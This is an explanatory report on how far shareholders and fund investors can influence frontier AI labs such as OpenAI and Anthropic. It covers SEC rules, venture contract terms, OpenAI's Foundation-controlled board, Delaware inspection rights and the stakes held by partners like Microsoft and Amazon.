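# How far public-market investors can influence privately held frontier AI labs

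## What shareholders can do, and why private companies escape most of it

Frontier AI labs develop the most capable general-purpose AI models. They include OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Anthropic, which makes Claude; Elon Musk's xAI; Google DeepMind; and the AI lab inside Meta. Pension funds, index funds and individual savers mostly buy listed shares, which trade on a stock exchange. Besides a claim on profits, a listed share usually gives its owner the right to vote on who runs the company, put resolutions to it and, in some circumstances, sue.

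Until 2026 those rights did not extend to OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI, because all three were private companies. They did not have to publish the reports required of listed companies, and most public-market investors owned stakes in them only indirectly, through listed companies such as Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet and Nvidia that had invested in them. In June 2026 SpaceX, which owns xAI, listed its shares, and Anthropic followed in November. OpenAI is still private. We can therefore examine both how much outside investors can influence a private lab and how much influence a listing adds when founders or a trust keep the deciding votes.

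### Stewardship and its tools

Investors call the use of these rights stewardship. *The UK Stewardship Code 2026*, published by the UK's corporate governance regulator, the Financial Reporting Council (2025), defines stewardship broadly as "the responsible allocation, management and oversight of capital" for the long-term benefit of clients and beneficiaries. This includes the decision to buy a share. A narrower definition is more useful for asking about influence. In this sense, stewardship is an investor's use of votes, dialogue, proposals and legal rights to influence how a company is run. Some investors delegate this work. In an example from the Financial Reporting Council, a small pension fund may leave voting and engagement to the managers it hires and only oversee them.

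The vote on directors has the most legal force. US public companies must hold an annual meeting at which shareholders elect the board, and shareholders get the voting papers, or proxy materials, beforehand (Pulitzer Center, *U.S. Regulator Proposes Another Blow to Corporate Transparency*). A private company's shareholders elect directors too, but a pension fund that owns no shares in the company can't vote. The shareholders are founders, employees, venture capital funds and corporate backers, and contracts between them often settle who gets a seat.

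A shareholder proposal is a resolution that a shareholder puts to a vote at a company's shareholder meeting, for instance asking the board to report on the risks of its AI products. Under Rule 14a-8, a US securities rule, a listed company must include qualifying proposals in its voting papers, so a small holder can reach every other holder without paying for the mailing. The vote is usually not binding. *SEC Move Would Make it Harder for Shareholders to Push Companies* (Attanayake, 2026) points out that companies can still feel pressure to take proposals seriously. This is presumably because directors who ignore a popular proposal face the same shareholders at the next election. The process depends on voting papers that the company must send out and a wide body of other shareholders to read them, and a private lab normally has neither.

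Proposals may soon become much harder to bring at listed companies too, which would make those companies more like private ones in this respect. On 16 September 2026 the US markets regulator, the SEC (2026), proposed to rescind Rule 14a-8, arguing that the rule exceeds the agency's statutory authority and intrudes on state law. State law and each company's governing documents would then determine what goes into the voting papers. No state currently requires companies to include shareholders' proposals in those papers, according to the Pulitzer Center. The SEC's *Rescission of Rule 14a-8 and Amendments to Rule 14a-4(c)* (2026) also proposes letting management use its own discretion more often when casting other shareholders' votes on proposals that the company leaves out of its papers but that still come up at the meeting. Those shareholders could opt out. The rescission appears still to have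 been pending on 1 December, when the shareholder advocate McRitchie (2026) published talking points in *Lobby Day* for persuading Congress to oppose it.

Private dialogue doesn't depend on any rule, since a fund manager can simply ask for a meeting and the company can accept or refuse. Listed companies have good reason to meet their large shareholders, because those shareholders vote on directors and can sell their shares. A private lab may also agree to meet a pension fund, particularly if it wants the fund's money, but a fund that isn't about to invest has little leverage.

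Anyone can write a public letter. At a listed company, the letter matters because other shareholders may read it and change their votes. US rules currently require large shareholders who campaign in this way to file a notice with the SEC, which puts their argument on the public record. The SEC has proposed to abolish these notices too, including voluntary ones. A letter to a private lab can work only by embarrassing it, and its writers will have few facts to use. When OpenAI took its first formal step towards a listing in June 2026, it had not publicly disclosed how much money it was making or when it planned to turn a profit, according to ABC News' *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO* (2026).

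To sue, an investor usually needs to own shares or have owned them. In a derivative suit, a shareholder sues the directors on the company's behalf, and normally only a shareholder can bring one. In a securities-fraud suit, an investor claims to have lost money by trading on a false statement, which at a listed company often comes from its public reports. Fraud law also covers private share sales, but only people who bought or sold shares can sue this way. Anyone else needs different grounds. Musk, for example, sued OpenAI as a co-founder and early donor, seeking to remove its chief executive, Sam Altman, and undo its conversion to a for-profit business. ABC News reported that he lost in May 2026 because he had filed too late.

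Shareholders who dislike a listed company can also sell their shares, usually the same day. If enough of them do so, the price falls, which hurts executives paid in shares and makes it more expensive for the company to raise money. Investors who own no part of a private lab have nothing to sell, and those who do own part of it often need the company's permission to sell.

### What makes a company private

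Whether a US company must report to the public depends on whether it has offered or listed its shares publicly and, if it hasn't, on how many people hold them. Size has little to do with it, even for a company as large as OpenAI, which was valued at $852 billion in June 2026. Its chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, said that valuation would put it among the 15 biggest companies in the S&P 500, the main index of large US listed companies.

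Most companies start reporting by choice. Under section 12 of the Securities Exchange Act of 1934, brokers may not trade a share on a national exchange until the company has registered it. To register, the company must describe its financial structure and the rights attached to each class of shares. It must also name its directors, its officers and anyone who holds more than 10% of a class, and give details of their pay and their contracts with the company. It must file its major contracts and up to three years of accounts, and then report regularly after registering. Companies generally take this on only once they decide that the benefits of going public outweigh the drawbacks, according to Cooley GO, a law firm's guide for start-ups.

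The exception is section 12(g), which can require a company to report even if it never lists. It applies to a company with total assets above $10 million and, in any one class of shares, either 2,000 holders of record or 500 holders of record who are not accredited investors (roughly, people whom the SEC treats as wealthy or expert enough to buy unregistered securities). A company that meets this test on the last day of its financial year has 120 days to register. Any frontier lab has far more than $10 million in assets, so whether it must register depends on the number of holders.

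A company can easily keep that number low. Under the SEC's counting rule, eCFR's *Definition of securities “held of record”*, a holder is a name on the company's register. A corporation, partnership or trust counts as one holder, however many people have a stake in it. The company can also leave out shares that employees received under a pay plan, provided the award was exempt from the usual registration of share offerings. This exclusion matters a good deal to a lab that pays its staff partly in shares.

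If 3,000 people each bought $10,000 of shares directly in a private lab, they would push it past 2,000 holders, and it would have to register after its year end. If they instead pooled their $30 million in a special purpose vehicle, an entity that exists to hold this one investment, the lab would add only one holder. Ordinary investment funds have the same effect unintentionally, since a fund with a million customers also counts as one holder.

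If the company knows, or has reason to know, that people are using a form of holding "primarily to circumvent" section 12(g), it must count the investors behind the vehicle. But it is probably hard to show that evasion was the main purpose, because investors pool their money for many ordinary reasons, such as sharing legal costs or reaching a minimum investment. The company must also generally count individual certificate holders when shares are held in a voting trust or under a deposit agreement.

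Besides going without the reports, savers who invest in a lab indirectly through a pooled vehicle generally have no vote in the lab and no right to its information, because the vehicle owns the shares and its manager deals with the lab.

When OpenAI announced its confidential filing, it said that some of the things it wanted to do were "likely easier as a private company", according to the statement reproduced in CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO* (2026). Two months earlier, Friar had told the Associated Press that once a company is public, "people are checking your balance sheet, the SEC is governing you". She meant this as an argument for listing, because the scrutiny gives a company credibility.

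### Where the labs stood in December 2026

OpenAI announced on 8 June 2026 that it had filed confidentially for an initial public offering (IPO), the first sale of a company's shares to the public. In a confidential filing, SEC staff review a draft before the public sees it, so the filing gave investors no new information about the company. The expected date of the IPO has since moved back. In September, Altman said that OpenAI would not rush to go public (Estrada, 2026, *OpenAI’s IPO wait grows longer as AI safety fears mount*). On 4 November, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said that the company expected to be ready in 2027 (Kitson, 2026, *OpenAI expects to be ready for an IPO in 2027*).

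The latest account, EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026), is short and names no source. It reports that OpenAI plans to list in the first half of 2027 and is seeking up to $20 billion privately at a target valuation of $1.25 trillion. In September the company had wanted $30 billion at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion, but it reportedly cut both figures because investors showed less interest than it had expected. If that is right, investors who had no vote in OpenAI still affected its plans by declining to buy.

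The two labs that went public raised record amounts. SpaceX launched its offering on 12 June, as WXYZ's *Elon Musk on brink of becoming world’s first trillionaire* (2026) reported, and raised $75 billion. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion in November, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Its shares began trading on 19 November, and Scripps News' *Anthropic begins trading as a $1.5 trillion company in the biggest IPO* (2026) reported its value as $1.5 trillion.

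| Lab | Status in December 2026 | What an investor could buy on an exchange |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Private; announced a confidential IPO filing on 8 June 2026; expects to be ready to list in 2027 | No OpenAI shares, only shares in partners such as Microsoft |
| xAI | Part of SpaceX, which listed in June 2026 | SpaceX shares, which cover rockets and satellites as well as AI |
| Anthropic | Listed on Nasdaq since 19 November 2026 | Anthropic's ordinary shares |
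| Google DeepMind | Unit of Alphabet, a listed company | Alphabet shares |
| Meta's AI lab | Unit of Meta, a listed company | Meta shares |
| Smaller labs such as Mistral AI and Safe Superintelligence | Private at the end of 2025 | No shares in the labs themselves at that date |

Shareholders can also struggle to influence labs that aren't private. Google DeepMind and Meta's lab are part of public companies, but neither holds a shareholder meeting that outside investors can attend. An investor worried about DeepMind's work has to raise it with Alphabet, where many other shareholders will care more about advertising revenue.

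### From saver to lab

Public-market investors usually own a stake in OpenAI indirectly, through other companies. A saver pays into a pension or index fund, which owns shares in a listed partner, meaning a publicly traded company that funds, supplies or distributes a lab, as Microsoft does for OpenAI. The partner owns part of the lab. Look-through exposure is the share of the lab's value that an investor owns through this chain, calculated by multiplying the stakes along it.

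Suppose a fund owns 8% of a partner that owns 25% of a lab (these numbers are invented too). The fund's look-through exposure to the lab is 8% of 25%, or 2%. If the lab is worth $400 billion, $8 billion of the fund's money depends on it, but the fund has no vote in the lab.

The fund has 8% of the votes at the partner, assuming one vote per share. The partner's board and executives control the 25% stake in the lab, including any votes it carries. So the fund must first persuade them or win over enough other shareholders to replace the directors. Even then, the partner has to get its way at the lab with a quarter of the shares. A saver who owns one ten-millionth of the fund has an indirect $800 stake in the lab but no vote at either company, because the fund manager normally votes the partner's shares.

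Owning a stake in a lab only through a partner company weakens shareholders' motive to influence the lab as well as their means of doing so. If the partner is worth $2 trillion, its $100 billion stake in the lab is only 5% of its value, and shareholders have plenty of reasons unrelated to the lab to keep or replace the board. Selling is also imprecise, since the fund would have to sell $20 of the partner's shares to cut its exposure to the lab by $1.

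After Anthropic's IPO, Amazon held 14.6% of the company and Google 13.4%, according to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026), a newsletter article that draws on the prospectus. Any extra shares the underwriters bought would dilute both stakes slightly. A fund with 8% of Amazon and 8% of Google's parent, Alphabet, would have a look-through exposure to Anthropic of about 2.2%. But Amazon and Google hold non-voting shares, which entitle them to as much profit per share as other owners get but generally not to a vote. Even if the fund persuaded Amazon's board, Amazon could not vote on most questions at Anthropic. Since November the fund has also been able to buy Anthropic's ordinary shares and vote them itself.

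## What a stake bought in a private funding round carries

An investor who wants a more direct stake than a listed partner offers can try to buy new shares from a private lab in a funding round. The lab usually agrees a price with one or two lead investors, and others then buy at that price. What investors get besides shares depends mostly on contracts, which tend to give large investors much more than small ones.

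### The standard contracts

Most US venture deals start from the templates in the National Venture Capital Association's *Model Legal Documents*, which include a certificate of incorporation, an investors' rights agreement and a voting agreement. Investors typically prefer these templates to a law firm's own forms, according to Gunderson Dettmer (2025), a firm that advises start-ups. A lab raising tens of billions of dollars can negotiate different terms, but the templates show what an investor would normally expect.

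Venture investors usually buy preferred stock, while founders and employees hold common stock. If another company buys the business, preferred holders can take their money back before common holders receive anything. Suppose investors pay $10 billion for 10% of a lab, and another company later buys the lab for $40 billion. The investors' 10% share of the price would be $4 billion, but they can take back their $10 billion instead. This right protects investors if they overpaid, but it gives them no say in what the lab builds.

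Private investors also need a contract to get regular information, since the company publishes no reports. The NVCA's version of the investors' rights agreement (NVCA 2024, updated October 2025) provides for this. Investors typically get annual and quarterly accounts and a budget, and must keep them confidential. A pension fund that found something worrying in them could raise it with management, but it generally couldn't publish it to win over other shareholders. Investors don't usually get safety test results or incident reports, so a fund that wants them has to ask for them specifically.

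Pro rata rights let an investor buy enough of each later round to keep its percentage of the company. Without them, an investor's share of the votes shrinks every time the lab raises money. Small buyers often get neither these rights nor regular financial accounts. According to *Investor Rights Agreement*, a law firm's guide, most rights under such an agreement go only to "major investors" whose holdings pass a set threshold.

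Protective provisions give preferred shareholders a veto over certain decisions, typically selling the company, issuing shares that rank ahead of theirs and borrowing large sums. Investors could in principle ask for a veto over releasing an AI model that no outsider has tested, but the standard vetoes all protect their money.

Using the veto usually requires a majority of the preferred shares, so a small holder can't use it alone. A fund that puts $50 million into a $20 billion round has 0.25% of the votes attached to that round's shares, and a smaller percentage if it has to vote together with preferred holders from earlier rounds. If the largest investors approve a decision, the small fund has to accept it.

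Voting agreements further weaken small shareholders, because those who sign promise to vote for an agreed set of directors, some of whom the lead investors may have chosen. Other large investors may get a board observer, who can attend meetings but not vote. A small buyer usually gets to choose neither a director nor an observer. Signing the agreement also commits its votes to other people's candidates, so it may have no real choice about who runs the company even if it owns voting shares.

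The voting agreement often also contains a drag-along clause. If the board and specified groups of shareholders approve a sale of the company, everyone else must vote for it and sell. Some clauses also make shareholders promise not to sue over the sale. In *New Enterprise Associates v. Rich* (2023), Delaware's Court of Chancery held that such a promise can be valid but cannot protect directors who intentionally harm shareholders.

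Finally, investors often need the company's consent to resell their shares. When the trading app Robinhood offered European customers tokens linked to OpenAI in 2025, OpenAI said that the tokens were not equity in the company and that it had not approved any transfer of shares. Consent requirements make it harder for an unhappy investor to sell, and they let a lab keep out a buyer it expects to be troublesome, which a listed company can't normally do.

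All these terms work best for an investor who owns a large share of a small company. The investors in a start-up's first venture round together often buy about a fifth of it. A lab already worth $1 trillion would have to raise $250 billion to sell a fifth of itself in new shares.

### Who chooses OpenAI's directors

Even a very large investor in OpenAI can't appoint a director. The business belongs to OpenAI Group, a public benefit corporation, which is a for-profit company whose directors must balance profit against a stated public benefit and the interests of people it affects. A nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, controls OpenAI Group through special shares called Class N. As long as the Foundation holds those shares, its board alone appoints OpenAI Group's directors and can also remove them.

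These powers appear in the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), which OpenAI signed to complete its restructuring in October 2025. Delaware's attorney general obtained the same commitment, according to Delaware News (2025).

The memorandum also requires OpenAI Group to get the Foundation's written approval before it sells the company or its material assets, or changes the public benefit stated in its certificate. It needs the same approval to create or issue any shares that can vote in director elections, with some exceptions for Class B common stock. A lead investor therefore couldn't get the usual right to elect a director simply by offering management more money, because the Foundation would also have to agree.

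OpenAI's *Our structure* gives the ownership of the company when the restructuring closed:

| Holder | Share of OpenAI Group, October 2025 |
|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation | 26%, plus a warrant for more shares if the price rises more than tenfold over 15 years |
| Microsoft | About 27% |
| Current and former employees, and other investors | 47% |

Ordinary shareholders' one power over the board is to remove directors by a two-thirds vote, but no more than a third of the board in any twelve months, according to Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), which cites OpenAI's certificate of incorporation. The campaign, whose authors include a former OpenAI employee, opposed the restructuring and is concerned that investors could use this power against directors they think care too much about the charitable mission.

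In practice they would struggle to use it. If each share carries one vote and the Foundation opposes the removal, then to reach two-thirds the other shareholders would need about 90% of the votes the Foundation didn't hold as of October 2025. They would need Microsoft's support, because everyone else held only 47%. Later funding rounds have diluted the Foundation and Microsoft, but probably not by enough to let the remaining shareholders reach two-thirds alone. Even if they succeeded, the Foundation would choose the replacements.

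By default, Delaware law also lets shareholders vote on mergers, the sale of most of a company's assets and many changes to its certificate of incorporation. OpenAI's investors may therefore get a vote if someone offers to buy the company, though the Foundation could still refuse the offer.

Different investors may also hold shares with different terms. OpenAI says all its equity holders own the same type of stock after the restructuring. But Donovan's *OpenAI Officially Forms Delaware Public Benefit Corporation* reports that the company's certificate of incorporation authorised up to 5.5 billion preferred shares in several series, as well as 17.9 billion common shares. That leaves room for later investors to negotiate their own terms.

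On safety and security, the memorandum requires OpenAI Group's directors to consider only the company's mission, not shareholders' financial interests. An investor that wanted a faster release therefore could not argue that the board owed shareholders the revenue, and one that wanted a delay would have to persuade directors it had no part in choosing. The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can also stop the release of a model. Its chair, Zico Kolter, testified in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI that the committee had formally requested two delays, according to Not For Private Gain (2026).

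The Foundation may be less independent of the company than its powers suggest, because almost all its directors also sit on OpenAI Group's board. They are largely appointing themselves when they choose the company's directors. OpenAI promised that within a year of the restructuring, a second director would join Kolter in serving only on the Foundation's board. Not For Private Gain found that OpenAI had not named one by September 2026, though it had added two directors, David Vélez and Robin Vince, to both boards. Both men run companies that are OpenAI customers.

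### Who bought OpenAI's shares in 2026

OpenAI closed a $122 billion round in March 2026, at a valuation of $852 billion including the new money. Amazon, Nvidia and the Japanese technology investor SoftBank had committed $110 billion of this, about 90%, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens the door to individual investors* (2026). Part of that money depended on conditions or was due later in the year.

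Several of the other buyers manage ordinary people's savings. OpenAI (2026) named Fidelity, BlackRock funds, the University of California's investment office and accounts advised by T. Rowe Price. It also named Temasek, Singapore's state investment company, and MGX, an Abu Dhabi investor.

OpenAI raised money from individuals through banks for the first time, taking in over $3 billion. Axios reported that the buyers were clients of three very large banks and bought in a private placement, a sale to selected investors without a public offering. Friar, OpenAI's finance chief, said the company wanted to offer people "access to the economic upside that it's driving".

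The sale gave these investors very little influence. At the round's valuation, $3 billion buys about 0.35% of OpenAI, or about one vote in 284 if each share carries one vote and all of them vote together. They may not hold those votes, since banks often pool clients' money in a vehicle that owns the shares.

OpenAI lowered the valuation in its latest round to $1.25 trillion, not including the new money, after some investors objected, according to Dina (2026) in *OpenAI funding round valuation cut to $1.25tn as UAE and Coatue lead*. Investors from the United Arab Emirates were leading the round with Coatue, a US investment firm. Reuters' *OpenAI gets $11 billion funding at $1.25 trillion valuation, source says* (2026), citing two investors, puts the original valuation at $1.5 trillion rather than $1.4 trillion.

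OpenAI closed the first $11 billion on 6 November, with SoftBank and MGX taking part. According to *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation* (Deutscher, 2026), it could raise up to $9 billion more. All these accounts rely on unnamed people or on documents that OpenAI has not published. If they are right, the first $11 billion bought less than 1% of the company.

As the price cut shows, an investor has the most influence over a private lab before it pays. Afterwards it holds a small stake that it may need permission to sell. An investor that wants safety reports or an observer on the board should therefore ask for them while the lab still needs its money. A lead investor probably has a better chance of getting them than a fund that joins late, because the lab can easily replace a small buyer.

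### Who holds the vote when a fund invests

Most savers who have money in a private lab got there through a fund, and the form of the fund determines who can vote.

| Route into a private lab | Who votes any voting shares in the lab | What the saver can do |
|---|---|---|
| Mutual fund or exchange-traded fund | Usually the fund's manager | Question the manager or sell the fund |
| Pension or sovereign fund that buys directly | The fund, or a manager it hires | Press the trustees or the government that owns it |
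| Pension fund that invests through a venture fund | The venture fund's managing partner | Press the trustees to negotiate terms with the partner |
| Listed investment trust or closed-end fund | The manager, under the trust's board | Vote at the trust's own meetings or sell its shares |
| Special purpose vehicle | The vehicle's manager | Usually only what the vehicle's contract allows |

Of these investors, a large pension fund that buys its stake directly is best placed to influence the lab. It can negotiate with the lab before investing and, if it gets voting shares, decide how to vote them. Many pension funds instead commit money to a venture fund for about ten years. They then have a contract with the venture fund but no direct relationship with the lab, so they need to settle any demands about AI with the venture fund before they commit.

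Mutual funds are less suited to holding these stakes because their customers can withdraw money on any business day, while shares in a private lab may take months to sell. US rules generally limit assets that can't be sold quickly to 15% of a mutual fund. Exchange-traded funds face a similar limit. OpenAI said in March 2026 that several exchange-traded funds run by ARK Invest would include it. Anyone who buys one of these funds gets some exposure to OpenAI, but the fund manager deals with the company.

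A listed investment trust or closed-end fund has a fixed number of shares, which investors trade with one another, so it doesn't have to sell its stake in a lab when they want to leave. Its shareholders can also vote on its directors, who can replace the manager or change the investment policy. If enough shareholders cared about a lab's conduct, they could change how the trust votes its stake, but the trust would still be a small shareholder in the lab.

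Special purpose vehicles give savers the least influence. Buyers have no vote, and they may be several steps away from the lab if one vehicle owns part of another. Destiny Tech100, a closed-end fund listed in New York, has used a special purpose vehicle to gain exposure to OpenAI. An investor in Destiny could vote on Destiny's directors, but the vehicle's manager would deal with OpenAI.

### What mutual funds ask for

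Fund managers might use their size to get better terms than individual savers could. Chernenko, Lerner and Zeng tested this in *Mutual Funds as Venture Capitalists? Evidence from Unicorns* (2021). They studied unicorns, which are private start-ups worth at least $1 billion. They combined data on US mutual funds' holdings with the terms in the companies' certificates of incorporation to compare funding rounds with and without mutual funds.

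Rounds that included mutual funds gave investors stronger redemption rights, which let them make the company buy back their shares in some circumstances. These rounds also gave investors stronger rights connected with a listing, such as protection if the company goes public at a low price, but less board representation. Funds whose customers' money was more stable were more likely to invest in private companies.

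The authors attribute these results to the funds' need for cash. Because customers can withdraw their money at short notice, a fund manager cares a lot about being able to sell the stake and has less reason to spend years on a board. This seems plausible, though the comparison can't fully separate what the funds asked for from the kinds of companies that accepted their investment. For example, a successful start-up may accept mutual funds because the funds don't want board seats.

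The study covers start-ups in general and predates today's enormous AI funding rounds. Still, its results cast doubt on the hope that savers' money will bring public-company stewardship into private labs. Fidelity and T. Rowe Price have large stewardship teams for listed companies, but negotiating for an exit doesn't give a fund any say over how a lab tests its models.

Money from mutual funds can also allow companies to put off going public, as Kwon, Lowry and Qian found in *Mutual Fund Investments in Private Firms* (2020). So a fund that buys into a private lab gives its customers a small stake but may delay the day when they and everyone else can buy voting shares.

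Investment by US mutual funds makes a little information public, because the funds publish their holdings and must put a value on private shares. Agarwal and colleagues found in *Private Company Valuations by Mutual Funds* (2023) that different fund families often valued the same company's shares differently at the same time. Outsiders can therefore see what several fund managers think a lab is worth, but they learn nothing from this about its safety work.

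### Inspecting the lab's records

An investor whose contract gives it no right to information may still have a legal right to see some records. Section 220 of Delaware's corporate law allows shareholders to inspect a company's books if they have a proper purpose, such as valuing their shares or investigating suspected wrongdoing. It covers both listed and private companies, so it applies to OpenAI Group, a Delaware company. A person who owns part of a special purpose vehicle normally can't use Section 220 to inspect the lab's books, because the vehicle is the shareholder.

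This right has helped investors whose contracts did not protect them. KT4 Partners, an early investor in the software company Palantir, asked for information while Palantir was still private. Palantir and a majority of the other investors then amended their agreement, removing KT4's contractual right to that information. KT4 turned to section 220, and in 2019 Delaware's Supreme Court ruled that KT4 could see some emails as well as formal records, because Palantir had handled important business by email.

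Delaware narrowed shareholders' right to inspect company records in March 2025. The law now lists the records they can normally inspect, including board minutes, papers given to the board and annual accounts. A shareholder must describe its purpose in reasonable detail, and each record it asks for must relate specifically to that purpose. If a company hasn't kept minutes or certain other listed records, a court can order it to hand over equivalent records. To get anything further, such as emails, a shareholder must show a compelling need and prove by clear and convincing evidence that the particular records are necessary.

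A shareholder who suspects that a lab's directors ignored warnings about a dangerous model can still get board minutes and papers, which could show what the directors knew. But engineers often discuss such warnings in chat messages and test logs that never reach the board, and the shareholder would have had a better chance of getting these messages and logs before 2025.

OpenAI's shareholders face a further problem because its Safety and Security Committee belongs to the Foundation, so the committee's minutes are probably not among OpenAI Group's records. The Foundation is a nonprofit and has no investors who could demand them. Shareholders might still see what the committee told OpenAI Group's board, if that appears in the board's papers.

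A general concern about AI may also fail as a proper purpose. In 1971 the Minnesota Supreme Court refused to let a shareholder inspect the records of Honeywell, a Delaware company. He had bought his shares because he opposed Honeywell's production of bombs for the Vietnam War, and the court objected that he had no real interest in the value of his investment. Delaware's courts aren't bound by that ruling, but an investor would be wise to explain how a suspected safety failure could harm the company, for instance through lawsuits or lost customers.

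Private companies can also ask shareholders to give up inspection rights in advance, and some put such waivers in employees' share agreements. In *Juul Labs v. Grove* (2020), a shareholder in the e-cigarette maker Juul had signed a waiver of his Delaware inspection rights and tried to inspect its records under California law instead. Delaware's Court of Chancery held that Delaware law governed his request, and it did not have to decide whether the waiver was valid.

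A professional investor's waiver of section 220 rights may well be enforceable. In *Manti Holdings v. Authentix* (2021), Delaware's Supreme Court upheld investors' advance waiver of a different right, to have a court set the value of their shares after a merger. Those investors were sophisticated and had lawyers, and courts might be more lenient with an employee who signed a standard form. A pension fund would need to check its documents before relying on section 220.

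### Asking for safety terms

Venture investors have some guidance on AI, but it involves much less than a veto. In November 2023 Responsible Innovation Labs, a US nonprofit, published voluntary commitments for start-ups and their investors. Start-ups were to forecast their products' risks, test the products for safety and be open about how they work. Dozens of venture firms signed up, agreeing to make reasonable efforts to encourage these practices and to consider them when deciding whether to invest.

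An investor could turn these general promises into contract terms. It could require a lab to send major investors a report on each serious incident, or to let an outside evaluator test a model before release. It could also make part of its investment conditional on the lab meeting these terms. The NVCA templates now include terms for paying in stages when a company reaches agreed milestones, so the contract would need little new language. It would be harder to define a safety milestone that the lab could meet only by addressing the intended risk.

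There appears to be no public evidence that a frontier lab has accepted such a term from a financial investor. Funding agreements are mostly confidential, so such terms may exist. The publicly known conditions are commercial. Axios reported, for instance, that Amazon made $35 billion of its commitment to OpenAI depend on conditions such as a listing by the end of 2028.

In 2025, OpenAI accepted detailed public conditions on safety from the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who oversee charities and could have objected to its restructuring. The conditions included its safety committee's power to halt a release and the rule that directors put the mission first.

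## What the listed partners' stakes allow them to do

In October 2025, Microsoft owned slightly more of OpenAI than the OpenAI Foundation did, but only the Foundation can appoint directors. Shareholders in a listed partner can therefore learn from the size of its stake how much of their money depends on a lab, but very little about what the partner can make the lab do.

### Stakes, votes, consent rights and control

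An economic stake is a claim on part of a company's profits, or on part of the price if the company is sold. Amazon owns 14.6% of Anthropic, so it would receive $146 million of every $1 billion that Anthropic paid out to shareholders, even though its shares carry no general voting rights.

The value of a shareholder's vote depends on which decisions shareholders get to make. At OpenAI, they don't choose the directors.

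A consent right is a contractual right to block a specified decision, such as a merger or a change of corporate form. The protective provisions in venture contracts are consent rights that investors usually must use jointly, but a large partner may negotiate one it can use alone.

Control is the power to decide a company's general policy. Someone with more than half the votes for directors normally has it. The OpenAI Foundation has it through its Class N shares. Anthropic also has Class N shares, but they carry no votes.

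UK merger law also recognises material influence, the ability to affect a company's policy without controlling it. It can come from votes, a board seat or a contract. A supplier that provides all of a lab's computing power might get the decisions it wants on some questions because the lab can't easily replace it, but determined directors could still refuse it on others, which they couldn't do if it controlled the lab.

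### What each partner holds

The table shows the main publicly known rights of five listed companies. The dates matter because the partners often renegotiate. Microsoft and OpenAI, for example, changed their terms in January 2025, October 2025 and April 2026.

| Partner and lab | Stake | Votes | Board seat, observer or consent rights | Exclusivity and revenue share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft in OpenAI | About 27% (December 2025) | Shareholders don't elect directors | No director; gave up its observer seat in July 2024; usual protections for financial investors (March 2025) | OpenAI products launch first on Microsoft's cloud; non-exclusive licence to 2032; 20% of revenue to 2030, up to a cap |
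| Amazon in OpenAI | Up to $50 billion committed (February 2026) | Shareholders don't elect directors | None publicly known | Only outside cloud company that distributes OpenAI's Frontier platform |
| Nvidia in OpenAI | Part of about $60 billion that it and SoftBank committed (March 2026) | Shareholders don't elect directors | None publicly known | None publicly known |
| SoftBank in OpenAI | About 11% (December 2025), with more committed since | Shareholders don't elect directors | None publicly known | None publicly known |
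| Amazon in Anthropic | 14.6% (November 2026) | Class N, no general vote | None publicly known | Main cloud provider, but not the only one; keeps a fee on Claude sales through its cloud |
| Alphabet in Anthropic | 13.4% (November 2026) | Class N, no general vote | None publicly known | Not exclusive; keeps a fee on Claude sales through its cloud |
| Microsoft and Nvidia in Anthropic | $5 billion and $10 billion committed (late 2025), plus shares bought at the IPO | IPO purchases are Class N, no general vote | None publicly known | Not exclusive; Microsoft keeps a fee on Claude sales through its cloud |

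The 27% figure for Microsoft's stake in OpenAI comes from Microsoft's report for the last quarter of 2025, which Game Industry Library (2026) summarised. Microsoft calculates this figure as if all convertible holdings had already become shares. If Microsoft bought nothing in the $122 billion round of March 2026, its stake would fall to roughly 23% once OpenAI had received all the money.

Amazon agreed in February 2026 to invest up to $50 billion in OpenAI, according to Index.vn, but $35 billion of this is conditional, which makes its stake harder to state. At the March valuation of $852 billion, the full amount would buy about 5.9% of OpenAI, and the unconditional $15 billion would buy about 1.8%. At the same valuation, the combined $60 billion from Nvidia and SoftBank would buy about 7%.

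### What Microsoft's agreement covers

Microsoft (2026) and OpenAI both published the main terms of their current agreement in April. Microsoft remains OpenAI's main cloud provider. OpenAI's products launch first on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, but OpenAI can now sell all its products through other clouds. Microsoft keeps a licence to OpenAI's models and products until 2032, but OpenAI can also license them to others.

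OpenAI also pays Microsoft a share of its revenue until 2030, up to a total that neither company has disclosed. The news article *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft* puts the share at 20%. The published terms don't give Microsoft a right to appoint a director, approve a model's release or see safety tests, though the full contract may give it more rights.

Microsoft had stronger commercial rights before April. When OpenAI made its deal with Amazon, Microsoft hinted that it might dispute the deal but never sued (Directions on Microsoft, 2026). Microsoft then accepted terms that ended its exclusive licence. The terms also ended Microsoft's revenue-share payments to OpenAI, and OpenAI's payments to Microsoft no longer depend on OpenAI's technological progress.

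Microsoft thus appears to have given up some of its hold over OpenAI's business, partly in exchange for more certain income. Its shareholders may well have approved. But an investor who hopes it will use its contract to make OpenAI more careful should expect Microsoft to be willing to trade away other rights too.

### What Amazon and Google hold in Anthropic

Amazon and Google also had no votes at Anthropic before it listed. Fortune (June 2026) reported, from court documents, that Google owned about 14% and that its contract capped its stake at 15%. Amazon held preferred stock and convertible notes, which are loans that can turn into shares.

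At the IPO price of $83, Amazon's Class N shares were worth about $161 billion and Google's about $147 billion, according to *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Amazon and Google together have fewer votes in Anthropic's director elections than someone who owns a single ordinary share.

The cover pages of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describe two exceptions to Class N shares' lack of voting rights. Holders can vote where the law requires it. Delaware law, for instance, generally gives a class of shareholders a vote on a change to the company's certificate of incorporation that would harm that class's rights. Class N shares also generally become ordinary voting shares when the holder sells them to an unaffiliated buyer.

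If Amazon sold its Anthropic shares to pension funds, the funds could vote them, although the company's founders would still have just over half of the general vote. Pension funds that want more say at Anthropic might do better to buy shares from Amazon than to ask Amazon to represent their views.

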